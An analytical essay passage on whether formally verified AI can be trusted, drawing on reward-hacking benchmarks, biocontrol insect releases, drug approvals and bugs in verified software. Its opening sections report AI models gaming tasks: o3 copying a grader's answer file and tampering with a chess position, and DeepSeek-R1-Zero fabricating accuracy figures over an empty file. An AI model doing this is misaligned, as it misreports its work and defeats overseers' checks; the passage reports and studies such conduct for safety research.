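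Some researchers have measured how often such failures occur. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski and colleagues generated many small artificial environments, each with a true reward and an imperfect proxy for it. As they optimized the proxy more strongly, the true reward eventually fell in about a fifth of the experiments. This is much closer to a base rate than anything on Krakovna's list, because the total includes the experiments in which the true reward didn't fall. But the figure also depends on how the researchers chose to generate the environments and how far they let each proxy differ from the true reward. Closer proxies would have given a lower figure.

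A more recent count covers language models that can run commands and edit files. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on tasks such as searching logs and training small prediction programs. Every task could be solved honestly, but shortcuts were also available. In one run, OpenAI's o3 had to extract identifiers from a large log file, which takes about eight steps if done honestly. It found a file containing the grader's answers and copied them in two steps. In another run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero made up plausible accuracy figures and submitted them with an empty file in place of the program it was supposed to train.

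Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate of such shortcuts, at 0 percent of tasks, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest, at 13.9 percent. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training as R1-Zero, took them in 0.6 percent of tasks. R1-Zero's later training consisted of reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well, while V3's relied mainly on imitating examples. Thaman presents this as strong evidence of an association, but not as proof that reinforcement learning caused the difference, because the two models differ in all of their later training.

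The samples were small. Each model attempted 40 single tasks and 35 chains of one to seven tasks, for a total of 180 tasks. The two DeepSeek percentages match 25 and 1 out of 180. If Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate is 0 out of 180, the rule of three puts the 95 percent upper limit on its true rate at about 1.7 percent, or somewhat higher if tasks in the same chain tend to go wrong together.

Missed cases could matter more. Software flagged the shortcuts, and Thaman found no others when checking 50 unflagged runs by hand. By the same rule, up to about 6 percent of unflagged runs could still contain a shortcut, ten times the rate recorded for DeepSeek-V3.

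The choice of tasks changed the results a great deal. In chains of five, models took shortcuts in an average of 8.1 percent of cases on the main tasks but only 2.3 percent on a set of smaller, simpler ones. If a share *w* of a benchmark consists of main tasks, its overall rate will be

*w* × 8.1% + (1 − *w*) × 2.3%

With equal numbers of each, the rate is 5.2 percent. If whoever assembles the benchmark chooses *w* so that only one task in ten is a main task, the rate is 2.9 percent for the same models.

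The test environment matters just as much. Thaman removed some of the opportunities for shortcuts, for instance by hiding the folder with the grader's answers, and o3 then solved the log task honestly. Such changes cut the shortcut rate by 5.7 percentage points (87.7 percent), from about 6.5 percent to 0.8 percent. The models completed as many tasks as before.

Other benchmarks would give different rates for the same model because their designers asked different questions. Thaman describes one, ImpossibleBench, whose tasks have no honest solution, so any model that passes a task has cheated. By contrast, a well-known set of long software tasks has no way to detect shortcuts, and a model that takes one gets a higher score.

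Rates for the same model can differ widely, as the results for o3 show. When researchers had o3 play chess against the program Stockfish, it tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74 percent of games. Summerfield and colleagues accept this figure, though they criticise other parts of the study. On Thaman's tasks, o3's rate cannot have been higher than 13.9 percent, the maximum for any model. Both studies counted the runs in which nothing went wrong, yet one rate is at least five times the other. Thaman's tasks were all solvable, whereas Stockfish is far stronger than any human and an honest player has almost no chance of beating it.

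Neither figure can be applied directly to everyday use. Thaman designed the main tasks to elicit shortcuts. If only one real task in twenty were as likely to elicit them, even R1-Zero's rate would drop from 13.9 percent to about 0.7 percent. But real work can also be longer and harder than the benchmark, and models that took almost no shortcuts on the standard tasks took more on harder versions. All 13 models also date from 2025 or earlier. Estimating the rate for a current model in a particular job would require checking every run in a random sample of the tasks people give it there.

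## What happened to products approved against explicit tests

No one has reported that the French officials in Hanoi had to show their rat bounty was safe before offering it, so nobody can say whether they misjudged a risk or never considered it. The record is more useful for medicines, formally verified software and insects released to control weeds, because somebody states the requirements and checks the product against them before release. Lists of approved products also exist, so researchers can compare later harms with the total number approved.

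These steps resemble those of verified AI, which has a specification, a world model and a verifier. The records can therefore help show whether the tests had covered the harms that approved products caused, information that catalogues rarely include.

### Most surprises were on plants nobody had tested

Before releasing an insect against a weed, biologists put it in a cage with other plants to see which ones it will eat or lay eggs on. They can't test every plant in a country, so they usually begin with the weed's closest relatives, which a specialised insect is most likely to accept, and then test more distant ones. Until about 1960, biologists either did no such tests or mainly checked that the insect would leave crops alone.

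Hinz and colleagues divided their records into 132 cases of attack on plants other than the target and judged whether information available before the release would have predicted each one.

| Cases | What people knew before the release | Closest fault in verified AI |
|---|---|---|
| 70 (53%) | The attack was predictable | Omission from the specification: the rules for approval allowed the harm |
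| 58 (44%) | Nobody had tested the plant | Omission from the model: nobody had worked out what the insect would do to it |
| 4 (3%) | The plant had passed the test | Error in the check |

Of the 62 unpredicted attacks, 58 (93.5 percent) were on untested plants. The matches in the last column are only approximate. Some officials may have foreseen an attack and accepted it because the weed was worse, which is a trade-off rather than an omission. Biologists may also have skipped a plant because they didn't expect the insect to eat it or because nobody cared if it did, so an untested plant could belong in either of the first two rows.

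The attack on fiddlewood, a popular garden tree in Australia, is a fairly clear case of a gap in the model. In 1995 biologists released a sap-sucking Mexican bug there to control the weed lantana, and it attacked fiddlewood too. More thorough surveys in Mexico later found the bug living on fiddlewood in small numbers. Hinz and colleagues think that biologists would most likely have tested the tree if they had known this.

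The 93.5 percent figure is probably too high. When it was unclear whether biologists had tested a plant, Hinz and colleagues looked at what other researchers had tested for insects released against the same weed at about the same time. If that didn't help, they assumed nobody had tested the plant. They don't say how often they did this. If 10 of the 58 plants had passed a test, the share would fall to 48 of 62, or 77 percent, and the number of errors in the check would rise from 4 to 14.

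The definitions also raise the figure, because Hinz and colleagues classed every attack on an untested plant as unpredicted. Attacks on tested plants are more informative. If the researchers applied this rule consistently, there were 74 such attacks, and the tests or other evidence had given some warning of 70.

None of this gives the error rate of the tests, which would require knowing how many plants passed, including those the insects then left alone. Hinz and colleagues report false reassurance in less than 1 percent of cases, but they divide 4 by the 1,517 releases, and each release could involve tests on dozens of plants. The number of untested plants is larger still. Insects could even be less likely to attack an untested plant than one that passed, since biologists choose to test the plants most at risk.

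The tests improved as biologists got better at choosing which plants to test. Attacks on untested plants fell from 54 percent of all cases for releases between 1961 and 1990 to 16 percent for releases between 1991 and 2008.

### Four plants that passed

The four cases in which a plant passed the test and the insect attacked it anyway had different causes, and only some were mistakes in the testing.

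Before releasing a leaf beetle to control a weed called parthenium, researchers in India offered it sunflowers, and it did not even nibble them. After its release, it ate young sunflower leaves in the fields. Later experiments showed that parthenium pollen had blown onto the leaves and stimulated the beetles to feed. The researchers had tested the right plant, but their cages lacked the pollen, so this is another omission from the model.

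The broom seed beetle is a better example of a testing error. Researchers tested it on tree lucerne, a fodder plant, in 1985, but only twice, both times with broom, its usual host, in the same cage. New Zealand released the beetle in 1987, and in 1999 people found it emerging from tree lucerne seeds. When researchers repeated the tests with beetles from New Zealand and from the original site in Britain, both groups laid eggs on tree lucerne. The beetle had not changed, so the first tests had probably been too small, or researchers had handled the beetles differently. Researchers had also tested a gall wasp in South Africa only with its usual host present. When its numbers were very high, it briefly attacked a commercially grown acacia.

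Researchers tested gorse pod moths from Britain, but the moths released in New Zealand in 1992 included the offspring of moths from Portugal, which did better than the British moths on plants other than gorse. Even a perfect test of the British moths would not have revealed this.

None of the four cases did significant damage. The worst damage came from insects whose attacks Hinz and colleagues classify as predictable.

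### The weevil that was safe for crops

*Rhinocyllus conicus* is a European weevil whose larvae eat thistle seeds. In the 1960s, researchers considered using it to control European thistles that had invaded North American rangeland. The rules did not require them to test native plants. They tested one native thistle, but only to see whether adult weevils would feed on it, which doesn't show whether larvae would destroy its seeds. Surveys in Europe had already found the weevil on several genera of thistle.

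According to Suckling and Sforza, biologists released the weevil in 1969 after tests showed that it was safe for crops. That result seems to have held, since they found only minimal effects on crops from any of the insects in their review. But the weevil also attacked native thistles, including *Cirsium canescens*, which has declined in places. Suckling and Sforza expect it to attack some of about 28 native species. In population models, the weevil also hastens the extinction of Pitcher's thistle, which the United States and Canada list as threatened.

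This is close to a pure omission from the specification. Better cages or more careful biologists would not have stopped the release, because harm to a native thistle was not a reason to reject an insect. But officials may have considered the thistles and accepted the loss, since Suckling and Sforza write that people in the 1960s valued crops highly compared with native thistles. The rules changed after the release, when nobody could recall the weevils.

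Adding native plants to the test did not fully solve the problem. In 1990 Canada released a related weevil, *Larinus carlinae*, after researchers tested it on five native thistles and concluded that it was unlikely to attack them. It now attacks several, including Pitcher's thistle.

Hinz and colleagues don't count this among the four errors. They put the attacks by both weevils among the 70 predictable cases, and note separately that in 21 of the 70 nobody had predicted how extensive the attack would be. Nineteen of those 21 involve thistle insects in North America. If a test that badly underestimates the damage counts as a failed test, the failures on tested plants rise from 4 out of 74 to 25 out of 74, or about a third. So the small number of false reassurances is weaker evidence for the tests than it first appears.

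Monitoring after release is also patchy. New Zealand probably does more of it than any other country, but biologists have systematically surveyed only 33 of the 50 insects and other agents released there. Eight have attacked plants other than their targets, which is 16 percent of the 50 released but 24 percent of the 33 surveyed.

### Medicines after approval

Drug regulators have a better list of approvals and a more active system for finding harm. Downing and colleagues (2017) followed all 222 new drugs and biological medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. The median follow-up was 11.7 years. About 71 of the products, or 32 percent, had at least one safety event after approval (Brennan 2017, *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*).

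Of the 123 events, 61 were new boxed warnings, the most prominent kind of warning on an American drug label, and 59 were safety communications, in which the FDA alerts doctors and the public to a risk. Only three were withdrawals from the market, affecting 1.4 percent of the 222 products.

The FDA requires that a new drug's benefits outweigh its risks, not that the drug be harmless, so it would be wrong to conclude that a third of the approvals were mistakes. When the agency learns of a serious risk but still thinks some patients should take the drug, it can require a boxed warning and leave the drug on sale. Withdrawals are closer to failed approvals, though counting only withdrawals would miss drugs that hurt many people before a warning reduced their use.

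The trials before approval could hardly have found some of these risks. Most trials the FDA relies on enroll fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist. Suppose 500 of the patients take the drug and none suffers liver failure. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 500, or 0.6 percent. If 100,000 people then take the drug, up to 600 of them could have liver failure without contradicting the trial. A harm that takes a year to develop would not appear in a six-month trial of any size.

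In the terms used for verified AI, the specification covered liver failure, but the model was wrong. Regulators used results from a few hundred people over a few months to predict what would happen to everyone who would take the drug for years. They knew this was a simplification and accepted it because longer trials would have kept useful drugs from patients. The published counts don't sort the 123 events by cause, so they don't show how many were of this kind and how many came from overlooked signs in the trial data.

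Downing and colleagues found more safety events among psychiatric drugs, biological medicines, drugs with accelerated approval (which the FDA can grant on early evidence) and drugs approved close to the agency's deadline. The last result might mean that hurried reviewers miss problems. But difficult applications probably also take longer to review, and the drugs in them may be riskier regardless of who reviews them.

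Newer figures are higher, but as with the insects, much of the difference comes from the threshold for harm. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* reports that 36 of 52 cancer drugs given accelerated approval between 2011 and 2020 (69 percent) later had some safety action. Of those 36, 33 had new entries in the label's ordinary section on warnings and precautions, which Downing and colleagues did not count. Only six had a new boxed warning, and two left the market for safety reasons.

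The counts also depend on how long researchers follow each drug. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a review of treatments first tested in rodents, cites an older estimate that a new drug has a 20 percent chance of a boxed warning or withdrawal within 25 years. A study that stopped seven years after each drug's introduction would have missed half of the new boxed warnings found in that older research.

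### Where the bugs in verified software were

Formally verified software is the closest of these products to verified AI, because its approval is a mathematical proof checked by a computer. The best-known test of such software is in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor. Yang, Chen and colleagues generated random programs with their tool, Csmith, translated each with several compilers and ran the results. If two versions of the same program gave different answers, at least one compiler was wrong.

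Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown compiler bugs in three years. One of the compilers they tested was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its main stages preserve the meaning of a program. Most of the bugs in CompCert were in the front end, which reads the program and which the proof did not cover at the time. Another bug made CompCert produce an instruction containing a number too large for the processor's format, because its model of the processor did not limit the number's size. The next tool in the chain caught the mistake. Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time looking for wrong translations by the verified middle stages and found none, though every other compiler they tested had bugs in its middle stages.

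*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined three systems that let several computers act as one even if some of them crash, and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the code that connected the verified part to the network, the disk or the operating system, where the developers had made wrong assumptions about how those parts behave. Three were in the specifications. The other two were in the verification tools, and could make them accept a program they should have rejected. The study found no bugs in the verified protocols themselves, where similar unverified systems often have them.

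In verified AI, those would correspond to eleven faults in or around the model, three in the specification and two in the verifier. The order is the same as for the insects if predictable attacks are left out, but the comparison is rough and three systems are a small sample. The researchers also looked hardest at the boundaries of the proofs because they expected to find bugs there.

Cases from 2025 and 2026 follow the same pattern. In February 2026 Symbolic Software (2026), a critic of the verified cryptographic library libcrux, described a bug in the layer of code that handles special processor instructions. The library's maker, Cryspen, could truthfully say that the bug was in that layer, but Symbolic Software called this "technically accurate and practically misleading", because the library gave its users wrong results. A week later Bhargavan (2026) wrote for Cryspen in *The strengths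 and limits of formal verification* that the company had begun revising its documentation to state more precisely what it had verified.

Both had a point, because the distinction between the layers helps someone who wants to know whether proofs work but not someone whose encryption failed. A count of defects should record the bug as a failure of the product and note that it lay outside the proof.

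A dispute about wording also followed the October 2025 announcement that engineers had verified "the correctness of all of the core" components of SP1 Hypercube, a system for proving that a computer ran a program correctly. Gunton, writing for the Ethereum Foundation, agreed that the work established strong security properties for some parts of the system, but he described known limits and newly discovered gaps in the verification.

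Errors in the checking software seem to be rarer, but they occur. Lean is a widely used language in which a computer checks proofs. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, showed that a bug in how Lean splits up text could make a few lines of nonsense appear as a checked proof of a theorem whose real formal proof takes 13 million lines. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. It was not in Lean's kernel, the small core program that makes the final check, so it didn't undermine Lean's logic, but it would still have fooled someone who trusted the blue check marks on the screen.

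In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) argues that people should stop speaking of "formally verified software" and instead name its verified properties. He writes that nobody has to review the proofs, but people still have to trust the definitions, the model of the machine and the program that checks the proofs. These correspond to the specification, the world model and the verifier.

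The part that people must trust can be fairly small. In *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), AI agents proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines and rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor, or 0.4 percent of the total. The earlier cases suggest that any serious mistake is more likely to be in those 26,000 lines, or in something they leave out, than in the other 6.5 million.

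### 123 libraries to watch

Neither Yang and colleagues nor Fonseca and colleagues could give a base rate, because there were too few verified systems to study. Such systems are becoming more common. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

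The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned these tests into statements about every possible input and proved them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover only 239 entry points, inputs under 64 megabytes, and single-threaded programs with fixed memory running on a model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. They do not rule out other bugs in the libraries.

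The Russian software news site OpenNET reported in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that Claude found and fixed hundreds of errors that the fuzz tests had missed, including one in libexpat, a library that many programs use to read structured text. So the proofs were useful before anybody knew how reliable they would be.

Because all 123 libraries are listed, somebody could count their defects in five or ten years and sort them by whether the proof covered them. A crash at one of the 239 entry points, under the stated conditions, would mean that the model or the checker was wrong. A crash at any other entry point would be outside the proof, and a leak of private data without a crash would be outside the specification. If people kept looking and found no crash of the first kind in any of the 123 libraries, the rule of three would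 put the upper limit on the share of libraries with such a crash at about 2.4 percent.

There are already two difficulties. Most computers and phones do not use RISC-V processors, so many people will run a differently compiled version of the code, and some will run versions without Claude's fixes. As with the gorse pod moth, the product in use would not be the one that passed the test. A low defect count would also mean little without a comparison. Anthropic is publishing specifications for programs that Claude could not prove safe, and those programs could serve as the comparison. But they may be harder to prove safe because they are more complicated, and complicated programs have more bugs anyway.

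### How the products differ from an AI system

In all three fields, much of the later harm lay outside what the tests had covered. The evidence is good for verified software and weaker for insects, where the tests missed or underestimated a third of the attacks on tested plants. For medicines, the claim is mostly inferred from the size and length of the trials.

The records also have a selection problem because they list only approved products. They show the harm caused by products that passed the tests, but not the benefit lost when tests rejected safe ones. Suckling and Sforza mention that some successful insects might never have been released if biologists had relied on laboratory tests that exaggerated the danger. A strict verifier could also exaggerate danger, and a count of its approvals would not show this.

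Weed-eating insects are a poor match for AI because nobody designs them to pass tests. Biologists discard candidates that fail, but they don't have thousands of variants of a weevil from which to pick one that happens to pass. The cage experiments also test only a sample of cases, and no proof covers the rest. But as with some uses of AI, people may be unable to undo the release of an insect.

Medicines come from a search through many candidates, and companies design trials with approval in mind. But regulators expect side effects, doctors can stop prescribing a drug, and millions of patients provide evidence about the same drug. Overseers would learn much less from an AI system that designs a different canal or power grid each time.

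Verified software has the right form, with an explicit specification, model and checker, but its subject is much easier to specify and model than the irrigation canal. Engineers built the processor and can look up what each instruction does, and a crash is simple to define. A verifier for the canal would need a model of water, parasites and the people who live nearby, and engineers have no manual that describes how these behave.

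## What the cases can teach about verified AI

The argument from history against verified AI has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Past optimizers met an explicit target and harmed something the target left out.
2. A verified AI's guarantee covers only its world model and safety specification.
3. The two situations are alike.
4. Therefore verified AI will often cause harm of this kind.

Some past optimizers met a target but made something else worse. Biologists released a European weevil that was safe for crops, and it ate the seeds of native thistles. Soviet factories met targets set in tons by making heavy chandeliers. But the best-known cases don't support this pattern. If the Hanoi bounty really increased the number of rats, it failed at its own target.

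Hardly anyone disputes the limits of the guarantee. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) come closest to doing so in *Provably safe systems*, where they write that physical, digital and social systems "can be precisely modeled as formal systems", but they also list as an open problem how to measure and limit the error in treating a physical device as a computation.

The argument doesn't justify the word "often". Even if verified AI were exactly like the historical cases, the right forecast would be the base rate, and the catalogues don't give one. Where researchers counted every intervention, the rates ran from 0.1 percent to 36 percent, depending heavily on what they counted as harm. Without "often", the argument shows only that a verified AI can harm something nobody wrote down, which already follows from the limits of the guarantee.

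### How a verified plan differs from a bounty

Most of the historical cases may overstate the danger, because nobody had to write down a model or check the plan against it. Verified AI would force developers to state their assumptions where regulators and outsiders could challenge them, which Dalrymple and colleagues count as a benefit. An official in Hanoi who had to list everything people might do to earn one cent per rat tail might well have thought of rat farms. AI systems could also help with such a list by proposing and criticising specifications, and by finding situations in which two candidate specifications conflict.

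The cases may also understate the danger, because officials compare far fewer plans than an AI system could. Suppose that one plan in 10,000 meets the specification but does serious harm through an omitted variable, and that the harmful plans score highest because they save money by ignoring it. An official who compares ten plans has about a 0.1 percent chance of including a harmful one. An AI system that compares 100,000 will almost certainly include one, and will choose it. A larger search makes this kind of harm more likely only when ignoring the omitted variable improves the score. If the harm were unrelated to the score, the chosen plan would have a one-in-10,000 chance of being harmful however many plans the system compared.

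Many bounty cases also differ in mechanism from physical side effects. The rat-catchers knew the rule and earned more by getting around it, whereas parasites spread through an irrigation canal because they can live in the water. A case of gaming is therefore weak evidence about a physical effect that nobody modelled. It is more relevant to the AI system itself, which may find an output that meets the specification as written but not as intended, as the Q*bert player did. A proof checker is much harder to fool than an official counting tails, but it checks only the properties that someone has specified.

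People can also respond to a plan in ways its designer did not expect. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model can list things people might do instead of predicting what they will do. The verifier then has to show that the plan is safe for every behaviour on the list. A rat bounty would fail this check if the list included breeding rats. Almost any other plan might fail too, because some conceivable behaviour would wreck it. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would produce "a sound overapproximation of human psychology", meaning a set wide enough to include whatever people do. The set would also have to be narrow enough for some plans to pass.

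### A theorem about omitted attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, also argue against incomplete objectives, without relying on cases. They describe the world by *L* attributes, which for the canal might include harvest, health and water quality. A person's utility increases with every attribute, but once the world reaches the limit set by a shared constraint, more of one attribute means less of another. The person gives a robot a proxy, an objective that increases with only *J* of the *L* attributes, and the robot maximizes it.

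If the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy will be at its minimum. To see why, suppose that health is omitted and is still above its minimum. The robot could raise the proxy by reducing health slightly and using the freed resources to increase the harvest, so the world has not yet reached its final state.

This need not be a disaster. In the paper's example, a system recommends content to users, and the designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose these two start at 2 and the other two at 6, for a utility of 16. As the system shifts resources towards the proxy, utility can at first rise to 20, with all four at 5. It then falls to about 14.1, with revenue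 and engagement at about 7.07 and the others at zero, which leaves users worse off than at the start, though the loss is limited.

The main theorem gives conditions under which a robot that keeps raising an incomplete proxy will eventually push utility below any level you name. The omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and for every level of utility, the states that are both possible and at least that good must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this second condition means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to something either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns can create these conditions, because each extra ton of grain is worth less than the last, while the health given up for it becomes more valuable.

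The theorem applies to a verified AI only if protecting the omitted variable uses up resources needed for the objective. This is plausible for the canal, since money spent on keeping parasites out could have been used to water more fields. But some side effects can be avoided without using up such resources, and others are beneficial. The possible loss also depends on what people left out. Omitting the colour of the canal's banks matters much less than omitting the health of people in the district.

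The system would also have to optimize a fixed objective as far as possible. Dalrymple and colleagues require a specification that can be satisfied completely, but this relieves only the pressure to optimize that comes from the specification itself. They set no conditions on how developers build the AI system that proposes the plans. If that system searches all the plans that pass for the one with the largest harvest, the theorem's reasoning still applies to anything that neither the harvest objective nor the specification covers.

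The theorem doesn't give a probability or show how soon the loss begins. In experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, optimizing a proxy eventually reduced the true reward only about a fifth of the time. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites both papers as work on limiting the strength of optimization to reduce the risk from a badly specified objective.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe two other remedies. If the robot leaves every omitted attribute unchanged, a suitable proxy rises only when utility does. But the robot would then have to leave alone things nobody has listed. The other remedy is for the person to replace the proxy at regular intervals. Small steps then increase utility if the robot wastes nothing and each proxy contains the attributes that currently add most to utility for the resources they use. The robot must also change the world slowly enough for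 people to react.

Dalrymple and colleagues similarly suggest approving a system for a limited period and shutting it down unless it passes verification again. That could work for the controller of a power grid, but it would not have worked for the thistle weevil, because nobody could recall the insects after they were released.

### When the argument behind a proof is flawed

A proved bound can also be less reassuring than it looks. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk report gives the probability of harm only on the assumption that its argument is sound. The overall probability is

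P(harm) = P(harm | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a verifier proves that a plan has at most a one-in-a-million chance of doing serious harm. Suppose also that the argument has a 1 percent chance of containing a flaw, and that a flawed argument leaves a 10 percent chance of harm. Then the total is at most

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001

or about one in a thousand, which is a thousand times the proved bound. Nearly all of it comes from the second term. Tightening the proof from one in a million to one in a billion would reduce the total by only about 0.1 percent, while halving the chance of a flaw would almost halve it.

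The same problem affects even smaller numbers. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano put the chance that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would cause a black-hole disaster at less than 10<sup>−40</sup>. Nobody can be nearly that sure an argument contains no mistake.

If a report estimates a risk at one in a million, a flaw in the report could mean that the risk is much higher, but it can't be much lower because the estimate is already close to zero. If the estimate were 30 percent, a flaw could just as easily mean that the risk is lower.

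Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its background theory, its model of the particular problem and its calculations. In verified AI, the proof checker checks the calculations, while the theory and the model both belong to the world model. A variable missing from the specification must also fit somewhere in this division. If "harm" means anything people would regret, the argument is sound only if the specification covers everything they would regret.

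The 1 percent was an assumption, and several kinds of record could improve on it. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Serious flaws must be more common than that, because many never lead to retraction. Ord and colleagues also use hospital records, in which roughly 1 to 2 percent of drug administrations involve a wrong dose. That figure is less relevant to verified AI because a computer checks the arithmetic.

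The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 is closer to what critics of verified AI worry about. American scientists predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb reached 15. Fallout irradiated a Japanese fishing boat, and one of its crew died. The designers were experts who knew the stakes, and they had omitted a physical reaction rather than people's response to a reward. Castle Bravo therefore resembles a verified plan more than any pest bounty does, but it is only one case, and people remember it because it went wrong.

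A flaw in a safety argument can also be harmless. A key study in the safety report for an accelerator at Brookhaven, New York, put the chance of producing matter that would destroy the Earth at less than two in a billion per year. The accelerator had been running for five years when Max Tegmark, who later co-wrote *Provably safe systems*, and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the reasoning. The report had used the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but nobody would be around to observe its destruction. Their corrected estimate was less than one in a trillion, so the accelerator was even safer than the report had claimed.

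Records of products that passed explicit tests are probably the best source, if people use each figure only for the quantity it measures. Only 4 of 512 insects released against weeds reduced another plant's population. That figure estimates P(harm) as a whole, not the chance of a flaw. The 16 bugs in three verified distributed systems suggest that flaws are much more common than 1 percent, but many of them may do little damage. A 50 percent chance of a flaw and a 0.2 percent chance of harm from it also give a one in a thousand chance of harm. It would be a mistake to multiply a flaw rate that includes every small bug by a chance of harm that assumes a serious one.

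A second argument can reduce the risk if it is independent of the first. Suppose two teams build separate world models, each with a 1 percent chance of a flaw, and harm can follow only if both models are flawed. The total risk then falls to about one in 90,000. But if neither team knows about a parasite, both models will omit it. If the models share half of their flaws, the total risk falls only to about one in 2,000.

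### Can an incomplete model be safe?

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that only proof is enough protection against a very capable AI system. They reason that a computer has a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful system may find it. This is a good argument for properties of a computer, but a proof about human health covers only a model of human health.

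Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that such models are far out of reach. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, made of 2 billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and predicting precisely what a new virus would do to it could require simulating years. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds likewise thought that proofs about harmful DNA would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

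A reader who commented on Dickson's post objected that the actual proposals are narrower. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a DNA machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which would not require simulating a body. But they also describe a machine that keeps the overall risk of harmful use below a set bound, so Dickson was criticizing a real proposal. The narrow version is more realistic but leaves more outside the proof, since a machine that can't make smallpox might still make a virus that nobody has listed.

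Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, replied to both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that safety requires a sound model, in which every statement is true, but not a complete one, which contains every truth. For example, "The temperature will stay below 50 degrees" can be true even if nobody can predict the temperature.

This reply is strong when applied to the canal. If the specification limits illness and the model allows illness to take any value, the verifier has to consider the worst value and reject the plan. A gap in a sound model therefore leads to a refusal instead of an accident. But a modeller who has never heard of schistosomiasis won't leave illness free to vary. They will connect illness only with the causes they know about, so the model will be unsound without anyone noticing. A proof can't reveal this error, because it takes the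 model as given.

A model in which anything can happen is always sound, but no plan would pass a safety check against it. Another commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called it "risible" to think that useful sound models are feasible. Ammann's example of a workable simplification is a table-tennis robot. Its designers represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and the robot beats most people. But as she acknowledges, nobody has proved a limit on the error of that simplification, which a safety proof would need.

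Dalrymple and colleagues have another answer to the claim that the world is too complex to model. They reason that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, then sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This seems right for the things a plan depends on, but not for its side effects. A system could predict the harvest very accurately without modelling the parasites at all.

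They also argue that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to prefer verified AI to an approach with hidden assumptions, though it doesn't show that the explicit ones are true.

Supporters would back up the proof by monitoring the system while it runs. The commenter who dismissed sound models thought monitoring an excellent idea, but one that "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". Under the formula from Ord and colleagues, monitoring is still useful because it reduces the chance of harm when the argument is flawed. If it prevented four-fifths of such harms, that chance would fall from 10 percent to 2 percent, and the total risk would fall from one in a thousand to about one in 5,000. But people who left parasites out of the model are unlikely to monitor them.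 Monitoring also needs time to work, and there was no time at Castle Bravo.

Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental as well as practical. Part of the argument is that even simplified versions of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete, so no known method solves every large instance quickly. That doesn't rule out verifying particular systems, since engineers already use solvers for NP-complete problems to check chip designs. In a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro made the related point that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify. They can do this with a lock or a processor, but they can't design a parasite or a village to be easy to verify.

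### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on verified AI since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. In November 2025 it cancelled a planned phase of machine-learning research, explaining that it expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon anyway (ARIA, 2025). Ammann reports in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that the £18 million set aside for that phase has gone towards tools for modelling and verification.

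The programme originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". Ammann, who now directs the programme, thinks timely international agreement has become less likely. The first applications are in cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes eight new projects, sharing £22 million, to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use.

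Ammann attributes the change of direction to faster AI progress and poorer prospects for agreement, not to doubts about world models. Still, the programme has begun with systems that engineers built and can therefore describe. The hope is to reach epidemiology and ecology later. Ammann suggests that the goal in those fields may have to shift from showing that a model is correct to showing that it is consistent, which would not rule out a model that omits the parasites.

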